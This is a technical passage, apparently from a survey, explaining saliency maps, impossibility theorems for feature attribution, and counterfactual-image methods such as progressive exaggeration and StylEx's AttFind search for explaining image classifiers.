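These attacks exploit the kinks in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps, as it does in the two-pixel classifier between the images (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51). Dombrowski and colleagues recommend replacing the ReLU, when computing the map, with a smooth curve called softplus:

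softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(β·z)) / β

With β = 10, each pixel's gradient changes from about 0.52 to about 0.48 between the two images, instead of from 1 to 0. A smaller β gives a steadier map, but the map then explains a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

A fragile map is not necessarily unfaithful. The gradient at the altered image is correct for that image, and if it differs greatly from the gradient at a nearby image, a faithful map has to show this. But someone who asks why a photograph was labelled "dog" has little use for an answer that would be different for an indistinguishable photograph. Fragility also matters when the person supplying the image or the classifier has something to hide. Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers for tabular data that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial records that LIME and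 SHAP generate, so the explanations looked innocent. An image classifier could in principle do the same by recognising masked images.

### When methods disagree about one image

Applying several saliency methods to one photograph usually produces several different maps, with no score reliable enough to choose between them. Going by the majority would be a mistake because the methods are not independent. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT's rescale rule and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation are equivalent on some ReLU networks, so three matching maps may be no more evidence than one. Methods can also agree because they all highlight the edges in the photograph. Writing about attention weights in language models, Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues (2021) for a related point, that testing a method by its agreement with another assumes the other method is nearly perfect.

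Saliency maps can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because the methods may measure different things, as they did for the two-pixel image. If maps that measure the same thing still conflict, the most direct check is to edit the disputed region in a few different ways and run the classifier again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the source tag onto a Ferrari.

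## What a saliency map leaves out

Suppose that a saliency map is faithful, so the classifier really does depend on the pixels with the highest scores. Someone looking at the map may still not know what the classifier found there. *Explaining in Style* uses this gap to argue for counterfactual images. Its objection is that heatmaps are poor at showing attributes without a definite location, such as size and colour, and that they show which areas to change but not how to change them. The argument runs as follows:

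1. A saliency map gives each location one number.
2. The size, colour, shape and texture of an object can all share a location.
3. Two classifiers that rely on different properties of the same object can therefore have the same map.
4. So a faithful map can show where the evidence lies without showing which property matters.
5. A number for importance doesn't describe a change either, so the map can't show how the property would have to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise.

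A counterfactual image avoids both problems because it must show the object with a specific new size or colour, and anyone can run the classifier on that image.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. It holds for maps as displayed, but the underlying data can include a signed attribution for each colour channel of each pixel. The pattern across many pixels may also carry information, for instance if only the outline of an object is bright.

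### Eye size, colour and shape

*Explaining in Style* gives the example of a classifier that tells lions from cheetahs, where Grad-CAM cannot show the effect of eye size. On VGG-16, a Grad-CAM cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Making a 20-pixel-wide eye a fifth wider adds two pixels on each side, usually in cells that the eye already occupies. A finer map might not help much, because size is a relation between the eye and the rest of the face. A larger eye would cover pixels that now show fur, so a map could reasonably highlight the eye, the fur around it or both. A highlighted eye could also mean that the classifier uses the colour of the iris, or the dark line that runs down from a cheetah's eye.

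Highlights on heart recordings are ambiguous in the same way. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, point out that a highlight on the T-wave, the bump after the main spike of a heartbeat, could refer to its height, its shape or the QT interval, the time from the start of the spike to the end of the T-wave. They grade explanations from level 0 to level 5, with heatmaps at level 1. Level 2 requires showing how changes to the recording would affect the prediction, and level 3 requires naming the feature in clinical terms. They suggest that counterfactual methods could reach levels 2 and 3, but do not test any.

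*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that placed three portraits in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmaps highlighted the eye region in all three. According to the paper's own method, the network had responded to large irises and round eyes in the first portrait, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the second, and mainly to wrinkles and tear sacs in the third. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or shape had mattered.

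A single pixel is enough to show how colour can drop out of a map even if the map keeps the signs and the three channels separate. Let the pixel be pure red, with red, green and blue values (1, 0, 0). One classifier measures redness and the other brightness:

redness = R − G

brightness = R + G + B

Both classifiers give the pixel a score of 1. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give them the same attributions: 1 for red and 0 for green and blue. If the pixel turns yellow, (1, 1, 0), redness falls to 0 and brightness rises to 2. The attributions don't reflect this difference because green is 0 in both the original pixel and the baseline. A white baseline would distinguish the classifiers, giving attributions of (0, 1, 0) for redness and (0, −1, −1) for brightness. The plain gradient would also distinguish them. A map can therefore contain information about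 colour, but only if the method and the baseline suit the question.

In the user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, outlines, tails and bellies much more often than those who did not, and mentioned colour and background less often. The paper suggests that maps might lead people to give too little weight to important attributes that the maps can't highlight.

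### When location is enough

These omissions don't matter for many tasks. *Explaining in Style* acknowledges that heatmaps are useful for finding which objects in an image contributed to a classification. A heatmap is enough for the source tag on the horse photographs, because the tag's colour, lettering and position are all irrelevant to whether the answer should be "horse".

Location can also be a useful first step towards identifying the property a classifier uses, as it was when Selvaraju and colleagues traced their doctor and nurse classifier's mistakes to gender. Saliency maps are easier to produce than counterfactuals, which require a generator that can produce the right kind of image.

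The argument for counterfactuals is strongest when a classifier relies on a relevant part of the image and someone wants to know what it uses there. A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph rules out some mistakes but shows little about how the classifier tells one species from another. Achtibat and colleagues observe that their attribution maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

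### Naming the property without editing the image

Concept-based methods offer another way to find the property. They identify patterns that the network has learned to recognise, such as fur or dots, and measure how much each contributed to the decision. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) hypothesises that attribution methods fail in various situations because people must guess which features the model detects, and it turns to methods that describe the features themselves.

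Concept Relevance Propagation (Achtibat et al.) extends layer-wise relevance propagation by treating each channel of a layer, meaning one feature map, as a possible concept. As it propagates relevance back from the output, it blocks every channel in the layer except the chosen one, so only relevance that passed through that channel reaches the pixels. This gives one heatmap per concept. To show what a channel responds to, the method also finds other images in which that channel was most relevant to the prediction. For the northern flicker, the most relevant concept was a dotted texture on the body, which the ordinary heatmap could not single out.

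A person still has to interpret the example images. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their own subjective reading of the examples. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that a channel need not correspond to one recognisable concept. They also doubt that earlier concept methods were always faithful, because many only estimate a concept's importance after the fact.

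Their solution is a network that explains itself. It includes sparse autoencoders, components that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned patterns. The rest of the network uses only this rewritten version, and its layers are of a special type whose output is always a weighted sum of the input, with weights that depend on the input. Each logit is then exactly a sum of concept contributions:

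logit of class c = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. This answers the "which property" part of the argument for a property that heatmaps handle badly, but it doesn't answer the "how" part. If someone painted the bus white, the other activations and the weights could change too, so the logit might fall by much more or much less than 4.3%. The method also requires a specially built network, whereas an auditor usually has to explain the classifier already in use.

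Concept-based explanations give the share of the score that a pattern received, but they don't produce an altered image. Counterfactual methods do, along with its score, but the changes they can show depend on what the generator has learned to vary.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

A positive attribution doesn't necessarily mean that more of the feature would raise the score further or that less of it would lower the score. People commonly read the sign as the direction in which the feature pushes the score, up if positive and down if negative. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, for example, describes a positive Shapley value as meaning that the feature generally increases the predicted risk.

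Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail completely, and the core of their result can be shown with one feature. Let t be the brightness of a patch, with 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the patch as photographed. Suppose one classifier's score is f(t) = t, while another's, g(t), rises to 2 at t = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at t = 1.

| t | f(t) | g(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
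| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |

Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the patch an attribution of 1 for both. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along the path from baseline to input. For f, the gradient is 1 throughout. For g, it is 4 over the first half and −2 over the second, which also averages to 1. But darkening the patch from 1 to 0.9 lowers f by 0.1 and raises g by 0.2.

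An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. If a third score rises to 1 at t = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at t = 1, the patch gets an attribution of zero, although darkening it to 0.9 raises the score by 0.2. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Each attribution correctly measures the difference between the input and the baseline, but using that difference to predict what happens near the input is a mistake.

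### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues released their theorems in 2022 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The theorems extend the example to models with many features and apply to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that, with a single baseline x', the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x').

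Linearity concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …. It requires the attribution of feature j to be the same as if the method had explained f_j alone. Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such models:

attribution of feature j = f_j(x_j) − f_j(x'_j)

Only the values of f_j at the input and at the baseline appear in this formula. Its behaviour just beside the input does not.

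The theorems treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. A person decides between two claims about the model near the input, for example that the score increases with feature j or that it decreases. The test may use the attributions in any way and may involve randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models whose score increases, that it answers "increases". Its specificity is defined the same way for "decreases". A coin toss ignores the attributions, and its sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1.

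The proof needs some distance between the baseline and the region that the question is about, and a class of models rich enough to bend freely in between. Bilodeau and colleagues consider neural networks rich enough. One can then start from any behaviour near the input and choose the rest of f_j so that its value at the baseline produces whatever attribution one likes. An increasing and a decreasing model can therefore have exactly the same attributions. Suppose that the test answers "increases" with probability p when it sees those attributions. It is right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second, so

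sensitivity + specificity ≤ p + (1 − p) = 1

No such test can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, someone who trusts the sign of the attribution 90% of the time is right 90% of the time about f in the table above and 10% of the time about g. The result also applies to searching for spurious features and to recourse, which means finding a change that would give a person a different decision.

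### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems concern the worst case, and a classifier like g might be rare. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often the sign of an attribution could mislead. Suppose the score changes at one rate over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and at another over the second half, with both rates drawn at random from the same distribution, equally likely to be positive or negative. The attribution has the sign of their sum, while the behaviour near the input has the sign of the second rate. The signs disagree when the rates have opposite signs and the first is larger in magnitude, which happens a quarter of the time. With four equal stretches and normally distributed rates, they disagree a third of the time, and with ten, about 40% of the time.

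These figures are only an illustration, since real classifiers don't have random rates. But the error grows as the score changes direction more often between the baseline and the input, and the path from a black image to a photograph is long. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once the task is clear, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

The theorems do not apply to the plain gradient for infinitesimal changes. At the input, the gradient is 1 for f and −2 for g, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. It is not guaranteed to do so for a change of a fixed size, such as darkening the patch by 10%, because the slope of the score may vary within that range.

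The theorems also don't cover methods that are not both complete and linear. RISE is one example because its two scores for the two-pixel image add up to 2, while the classifier's score rises by only 1 from the baseline. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models and shows that it has neither property. The method uses its scores only to rank components, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and their sum can't equal any particular difference in output. This proof therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that isn't evidence that the method answers questions about local behaviour correctly.

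*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to the theorems with another impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated models, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* shows that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which it describes as more surprising. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and the two-pixel classifier min(x1 + x2, 1) shows why that might help. No pair of pixel scores adds up to the correct output for every masked version of the image (1, 1), but a single score of 1 for the pair is at least correct for the full image. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair, since they recommend evaluating the model directly.

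*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a milder reading of the theorems, that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. Completeness was designed for questions about a difference from a baseline. This is a reasonable defence of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but it means accepting that they do not suit the use many people have for them. Chaszczewicz similarly concluded from the experimental record that researchers usually introduce explanation methods without guarantees for the tasks people later use them for.

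### Asking the classifier directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input in the way one cares about and recording the model's output. Rarer behaviours take more evaluations to catch. If 1% of the changes in some range would reverse the decision, 300 random changes from that range would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

With images, it is hard to choose which changes to make. Random changes to the pixels of a lion photograph add noise but will not give the lion larger eyes. Testing the effect of eye size requires a realistic picture of the same lion with larger eyes, which generative counterfactual methods try to produce. Counterfactual images are therefore one way to query the model directly, though this is an inference from the theorems, which do not prove it.

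An explanation may reveal little about a complex model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all functions that agree with the model's output on one input, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning less able to fit random labels. If the model is known to be a weighted sum, the gradient identifies it completely. If the model could also include tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle, so it is uninformative.

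Counterfactual explanations fail the same test when the model could be any differentiable function. The closest input with a different label would guarantee that every closer input keeps the original label, but in practice methods return some nearby input with a different label, which guarantees nothing about the others. Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative under further assumptions. For counterfactuals, it helps to know a limit on how fast the score can change, because the score of one altered input then also constrains the scores of inputs near it. An explanation can also be informative if it holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

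These results are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave their implications for images to future work. Their standard is also demanding, because it counts an explanation as uninformative if it reveals nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A counterfactual image still shows the classifier's score for that particular altered image, which may be enough to answer a question about one photograph. To learn how the classifier generally treats eye size, someone would have to make the same change to many photographs.

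## Counterfactual images and the first ways of generating them

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from a paper about data protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and his colleagues wanted to give people useful reasons for automated decisions without explaining how the algorithm works internally. For example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 could learn that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, the explanation lists some of the input's values, other values for them, and the score the classifier would have returned with those other values if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change to the input is as small as possible.

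To find such an input, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ·(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

over x', where x is the original input, f is the classifier's score, y' is the target score and d measures distance. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts the input instead. The number λ sets how much it matters to reach the target, and Wachter and colleagues raise it until the score is close enough.

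### The choice of distance

The image (1, 1) scores 1 under the two-pixel classifier f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1). If we want a score of 0.5, any image whose pixel values sum to 0.5 will do, so we use a distance to choose among them.

The squared distance is (1 − x1)² + (1 − x2)². It is 1.125 for (0.25, 0.25), which is the closest counterfactual, and 1.25 for (0, 0.5). The search gets close to (0.25, 0.25) only if λ is large. With λ = 1, the objective is lowest when the image is left unchanged. The best image scores 0.57 with λ = 10 and 0.51 with λ = 100.

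By contrast, the total change, |1 − x1| + |1 − x2|, is 1.5 for every image whose values sum to 0.5, so (0.25, 0.25), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) are equally good. The image (0.25, 0.25) gives the explanation that both pixels would have to be much darker, while (0, 0.5) gives the explanation that the first would have to be black and the second half as bright. Both explanations are true, and only the choice of distance favours one over the other.

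The starting point matters too. The gradient of the score is zero at (1, 1), so a search that starts from the original image never moves. Wachter and colleagues start several searches from random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as additional explanations.

The effect of the distance is easy to see in their experiment with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam result and their race. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. With the plain squared distance, one student's grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 while the exam result hardly changed, from 39.0 to 38.4. Another student's grade average became −1.6, which is impossible. This happened because grade averages span a much smaller range of numbers than exam results, so changing them costs little. Wachter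 and colleagues then divided each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature usually varies:

d(x, x') = sum over features k of |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

With this distance, the first student's grades stayed the same and the exam result fell to 34.0.

The explanations for the Black students in the examples also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network used race. The explanations for white students did not change race, although the network was the same. A classifier may therefore still use a property that a counterfactual leaves unchanged.

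### Why the formula alone produces adversarial examples

Suppose that each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 photograph runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 in the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that favors "dog" shifts this difference by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5. If the cat logit was 4 and the dog logit was 3, the decision changes from "cat" to "dog", though the new photograph would look the same to a person. The squared distance between the two images is about 15, the same as for turning five black pixels white.

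The formula therefore tends to return adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, so its result is "a counterfactual by a different name". A distance that favours changing few pixels doesn't solve the problem. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) note in *ECINN* that changing a single pixel can be enough to change a prediction, and such an image is no more realistic.

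Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must be close to the original and also come from a "possible world". They thought researchers would need a better description of natural images before they could rely on counterfactuals for images.

Later methods get this description from a generative model. One way to use it is to search only among the images that a generator G can produce. The generator makes each image from a list of numbers z, called a latent code, so the search adjusts z instead of the pixels:

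λ·(f(G(z)) − y')² + d(x, G(z))

If the generator produces only realistic images, the search can't return invisible noise. In the two-pixel example, suppose both pixels are always equal in real images. The generator can then produce only images of the form (t, t), and the answer is (0.25, 0.25) under either distance. But this answer depends on what the generator learned about images as well as on the classifier.

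### What a counterfactual image is not

A counterfactual image and an adversarial example can both satisfy the original formula, but a counterfactual image has to change something a person can see, such as the size of a cat's pupils. An adversarial example shows that the classifier reacts to tiny changes, but a person who compares it with the original can't name a property that changed the classifier's output.

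A counterfactual image changes the classifier's score while keeping as much of the original as possible. A photograph of a dog is realistic and gets a different score from a photograph of a cat, but it explains little about the cat's score because the two photographs also differ in background, pose and lighting.

Causal counterfactuals are about the world rather than the classifier. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but doesn't make the person trustworthy. A causal counterfactual would also include the consequences of a change. If a patient had been twenty years younger, for instance, much else in the X-ray might have looked different. Wachter and colleagues treat the input's variables as independent, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. Hvilshøj and colleagues call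 the shared name "counterfactual" unfortunate and keep it only for consistency with earlier work.

### Swapping patches between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoided generating images. They took a second photograph that the classifier assigns to another class and looked for the fewest patches that would change the decision when copied into the first photograph.

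Their method runs both photographs through the convolutional layers of the classifier, which in their experiment with birds gave grids of 7 by 7 cells. It copies one cell of the second grid into one cell of the first and runs the result through the rest of the network. After trying all 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations, it keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other class. It then repeats the search until the decision changes.

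With a network trained to recognise 200 bird species, this took Goyal and colleagues 7.4 swaps on average when they chose the other species at random and 5.3 when they chose a similar one. Agreement on the most important cell was 78% across different photographs of the same other species and 42% across different species. The lower agreement across species is reasonable, since "why not a cormorant?" and "why not a sparrow?" should have different answers.

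Some of the swaps made no sense, such as replacing a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The swapped patches showed the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, reduced this problem by using a separate network to estimate whether two patches show the same part, and by drawing patches from several photographs. They report explanations that are 27% more consistent in matching body parts.

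One remaining problem is that the swap takes place in the feature maps. Goyal and colleagues also pasted the patches together into a picture, but only as an illustration, and the classifier's new decision isn't based on that picture. The method also can't show anything that the second photograph doesn't contain, such as the same bird with a slightly longer beak. Vandenhende and colleagues still saw reason to avoid generators, because realistic images are hard to produce, which had limited many generative methods to small-scale problems.

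### One direction through a generator

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a generator to find out what makes an image memorable. Their classifier's place was taken by MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture. The generator was BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. They looked for a single direction θ in the space of latent codes such that a step of size α along it would change MemNet's score by α. To find it, they minimised the average over many codes z and steps α of

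[A(G(z + α·θ)) − (A(G(z)) + α)]²

where A is MemNet's score. On new images, the score rose by 0.68 on average for each unit of α, so the direction worked, though less strongly than requested.

As α increased, the main object often became larger, rounder or squarer, and moved towards the centre. Backgrounds became simpler and colours brighter. Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the images in an online memory game, where people recognised the altered ones more often. MemNet had therefore learned something about human memory, at least for these images.

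GANalyze works well for finding out what a network generally responds to, but it starts from generated images, so in this form it can't explain the score of a particular photograph. It also uses the same direction for every image.

### Progressive exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, start from a real image and produce a series of versions that the classifier scores higher and higher, or lower and lower. They train a conditional GAN, which takes an instruction along with its usual input. An encoder E turns the image x into a latent code, and the generator receives this code together with the score that the new image should get:

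x_δ = G(E(x), score bin of f(x) + δ)

The bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps. A user can raise or lower δ and watch the image cross the point where the decision changes.

Singla and colleagues train the generator on three requirements. The images must look real to the GAN's second network. They must get the requested score, which a penalty enforces. If the target is t and the classifier returns s, the penalty is

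t·ln(t/s) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − s))

which is zero when s = t, and about 0.15 if the target is 0.85 and the image scores only 0.6. Finally, asking for no change must return the original image, and reversing a change must restore it. This last requirement keeps the generator from replacing the person in the picture.

The method worked well on faces. For a classifier that recognises smiles, a face recognition network matched 85.3% of the altered faces to the original person. On chest X-rays, with a classifier for an enlarged heart, the average heart size grew with the requested score. This fits the medical definition, which the generator had not been given. But the generator did not reliably preserve finer details such as the shape of the collar bones. A doctor who saw the collar bones change could not tell whether the classifier had used them or the generator had failed to copy them.

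### Decoding a step exactly

A generator can miss the requested score because it is a separate network that has to learn what the classifier responds to. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoid this by using an invertible network as the classifier. Such a network loses no information between input and output, so running it backwards turns any internal representation z into exactly one image.

Their classifier assigns an image to the class whose centre μ is closest to z = f(x), where f is now the invertible network. The centres belong to normal distributions with unit variance. If all classes are equally common, the log-odds of class q against class p are

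L(z) = ½·‖z − μ_p‖² − ½·‖z − μ_q‖² = w·z + b, where w = μ_q − μ_p

In the space of z, the classifier is therefore just a weighted sum, and its weight vector w points from one centre to the other. A step along w raises the log-odds by a known amount:

L(z + α·w) = L(z) + α·‖w‖²

If the centres are 4 apart, ‖w‖² is 16. An image with log-odds of −4 reaches the boundary at α = 0.25, and running the network backwards from that point shows what the image looks like there. Hvilshøj and colleagues use the average z of the training images assigned to each class instead of the centres, so their direction may differ slightly from w. The images reached the target class in their experiments, but they can't guarantee this.

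They produce two images for each explanation. The "tipping-point" image lies on the classifier's decision boundary and shows the change needed to reach it. It may be hard to interpret, for example if a cat's ears are halfway to a dog's. The "convincing" image lies well inside the other class, where the ears are clearly a dog's, but it may change more than is necessary to cross the boundary.

The calculation takes one forward and one backward run. It requires the classifier itself to be invertible, so it can't explain an ordinary classifier. Invertible networks also have a trade-off between classification accuracy and image quality. A later section describes a user study of counterfactuals from an invertible network.

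### When everything changes at once

Suppose that a classifier's score depends on how much a person smiles, with a weight of 3, and on how masculine the face looks, with a weight of 1. We want to raise the score by 5. The least squared change is proportional to the weights:

change = 5·(3, 1) / (3² + 1²) = (1.5, 0.5)

The face smiles more and also looks more masculine. Someone who sees only this image can't tell how much each change contributed. The smile might account for the whole effect, or either change alone might have been enough. The smallest total change would alter only the smile, by 5/3, and would not show that the classifier also uses gender.

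Singla and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They trained a smile classifier on data in which all the smiling faces were male. When their method removed the smile, a separate gender classifier found that gender had changed in 35% of the images, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data. They then showed online workers images generated for the biased classifier and asked whether the smile was changing or both smile and gender were. The workers chose both only 12.5% of the time, partly because gender did not change in most of the images. Singla and colleagues also describe the changes as very subtle and spread over large regions of the face.

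A generator also adds ambiguity because it tends to change properties that occur together in its training data. If older people in the data often wear glasses, making a face older may add glasses even when the classifier ignores them.

Measuring the changes afterwards doesn't separate their effects either. Goetschalckx and colleagues measured seven properties that their method altered, and six of them predicted whether people would remember an image. But the method had changed them together, so it is hard to tell which ones affected memorability.

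One response is to look for several counterfactuals. *DISSECT* (2021) criticises progressive exaggeration for finding only one way to change the decision, and tests a version whose generator takes an extra input that selects among several. Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, found several directions that change the scores about as much as GANalyze's single one but produce visibly different images. DiVE (Diverse Valuable Explanations, 2021) searches for several changes to one image's latent code at once and penalises changes that resemble each other. It is also designed to avoid trivial answers, such as adding a smile to change the decision of a smile classifier. That tells a developer nothing new, while a change of gender would expose a bias.

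Several counterfactuals are more informative than one, but each may still change more than one property at once. Finding out whether the smile or the gender matters to the classifier requires changing one, holding the other fixed, and running the classifier again. The generator must therefore have a separate control for each property. StylEx obtains these controls by training the generator together with the classifier's output.

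## StylEx: explaining a classifier one visual attribute at a time

Oran Lang and colleagues at Google built StylEx and described it in *Explaining in Style*. StylEx trains a generator to reproduce photographs so that the classifier scores the copies like the originals. It then searches the generator's internal settings for those that change the classifier's score when adjusted one at a time. The generator is a modified StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes realistic images and has settings suited to this search.

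### Style coordinates

In the simplest GANs, a list of random numbers enters the first layer of the generator, and the later layers receive only what the earlier ones pass on. StyleGAN2 first turns the random list into another list of numbers, w, and gives w to every layer. Layer r computes its own settings from it:

s_r = A_r·w + b_r

The matrix A_r and the constants b_r are learned in training. The settings in s_r are the layer's style coordinates. Each one multiplies one of the feature maps that enter the layer, so raising it strengthens that map's contribution to the image. StyleSpace consists of the thousands of style coordinates from all the layers.

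Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman observed in 2020 that many of these coordinates change one visual property and leave the rest of the image alone. Adjusting such coordinates could remove a person's smile without also changing the gender of the face, which progressive exaggeration could not guarantee. To find the coordinates for a known property, they compared each coordinate's values in images with and without the property, and picked the coordinates with the largest difference relative to their usual variation.

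That is not enough to explain a classifier. A coordinate may differ strongly between cats and dogs even though the classifier ignores it. A generator trained only to make realistic images may also have no coordinate for a detail the classifier depends on. Lang and colleagues changed the search to deal with the first problem and the training to deal with the second.

### Training the generator with the classifier

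StylEx trains an encoder E, the generator G and a discriminator D (the second network of a GAN). The weights of the classifier C stay fixed during training.

For each training photograph x, the encoder produces a list E(x) of 512 numbers. StylEx appends the classifier's output for the photograph, which makes 514 numbers for a two-class classifier, and the generator's layers compute their style coordinates from this longer list. The result is a reconstruction of the photograph:

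x' = G(E(x), C(x))

The encoder lets StylEx explain real photographs, whereas GANalyze could start only from images its generator had produced. It also means that each reconstruction has an original, so training can compare the classifier's scores for the two.

The classifier's output is now part of the list, so it feeds directly into every style coordinate. Lang and colleagues added it to help StyleSpace hold more attributes that affect the decision. Giving the generator a different classifier output could in principle also produce a counterfactual, much as progressive exaggeration does, but that would change all the coordinates at once, so StylEx takes its explanations from single coordinates.

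The training minimises a sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The adversarial loss L_adv is small when the discriminator takes the reconstruction for a real photograph. The term L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in w to change the image by equal amounts. The reconstruction loss keeps the copy close to the original:

L_rec = ‖x' − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x', x) + ‖E(x') − E(x)‖₁

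Its first term measures the pixel differences between the original and the copy. The second, LPIPS, compares how a separate, already trained network responds to the two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better. The third runs the copy through the encoder again and penalises any difference from the original's code. The formula is written as an unweighted sum, but the replication study *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) lists weights of 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 for each of the others.

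The classifier loss L_cls is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's output on the reconstruction and its output on the original. If p_c is the probability of class c for the photograph and p'_c its probability for the copy, then

L_cls = KL(C(x') ‖ C(x)) = sum over classes c of p'_c·ln(p'_c / p_c)

This term is zero when the two outputs agree and grows as they diverge. A copy that looks almost perfect is still useless for explaining a decision if the classifier classifies it differently from the original. None of the other terms directly penalises that difference.

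### The AttFind search

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter to the classifier. It takes a target class y, such as "dog", and a set X of images that the classifier assigns to some other class. It then works in rounds:

1. For each image in X and each style coordinate not yet chosen, move the coordinate by a fixed amount, once up and once down, generate the altered image and record how much the logit of class y changes.
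2. Average these changes over the images. If moving a coordinate up and moving it down both raise the average logit, discard the coordinate.
3. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove from X every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold t when this coordinate moved. The coordinate counts as explaining those images.

The removal in the last step has a larger effect on the outcome than one might expect. Suppose that X holds three photographs of cats, that t is 1, and that moving three coordinates in their better directions changes the "dog" logit as follows (the numbers are made up):

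| Photograph | Ear shape | Open mouth | Pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.1 |

AttFind chooses ear shape first and removes photographs A and B. Only C is left, and its best coordinate is the open mouth. Pupil size has the second-largest average effect, but AttFind skips it because it matters only for cats that ear shape has already explained. The resulting short list covers as many images as possible and may differ from the list of coordinates with the strongest effects.

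The paper gives two conflicting versions of the stopping rule. In the text, Lang and colleagues write that the search repeats until no images are left or it has found M coordinates. The loop should therefore continue only while images remain and it has found fewer than M coordinates, but the algorithm box prints "or" instead of "and". With "or" and M set to 3, the search in the example would continue after photograph C was removed, with no images left to average over. If one image never passed the threshold, the search would also continue past M until it ran out of coordinates. Lang and colleagues almost certainly meant the version in the text.

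AttFind discards coordinates that raise the logit whether they are increased or decreased. This makes the results easier to read, since "larger pupils look more like a dog" is a clear statement. But a classifier might respond to pupils that are either larger or smaller than a cat's normally are, and AttFind would leave that property out however much the classifier depended on it.

The search changes the image and runs the classifier again, whereas Wu and colleagues' method looks for coordinates that go along with a label. In this respect it follows the advice, drawn from the impossibility theorems, to query the model directly. Lang and colleagues note that the average change can be viewed as an estimate of an average causal effect. With 250 photographs and 5,000 coordinates, for example, the first round needs 2.5 million generated images, although later rounds can reuse the same scores.

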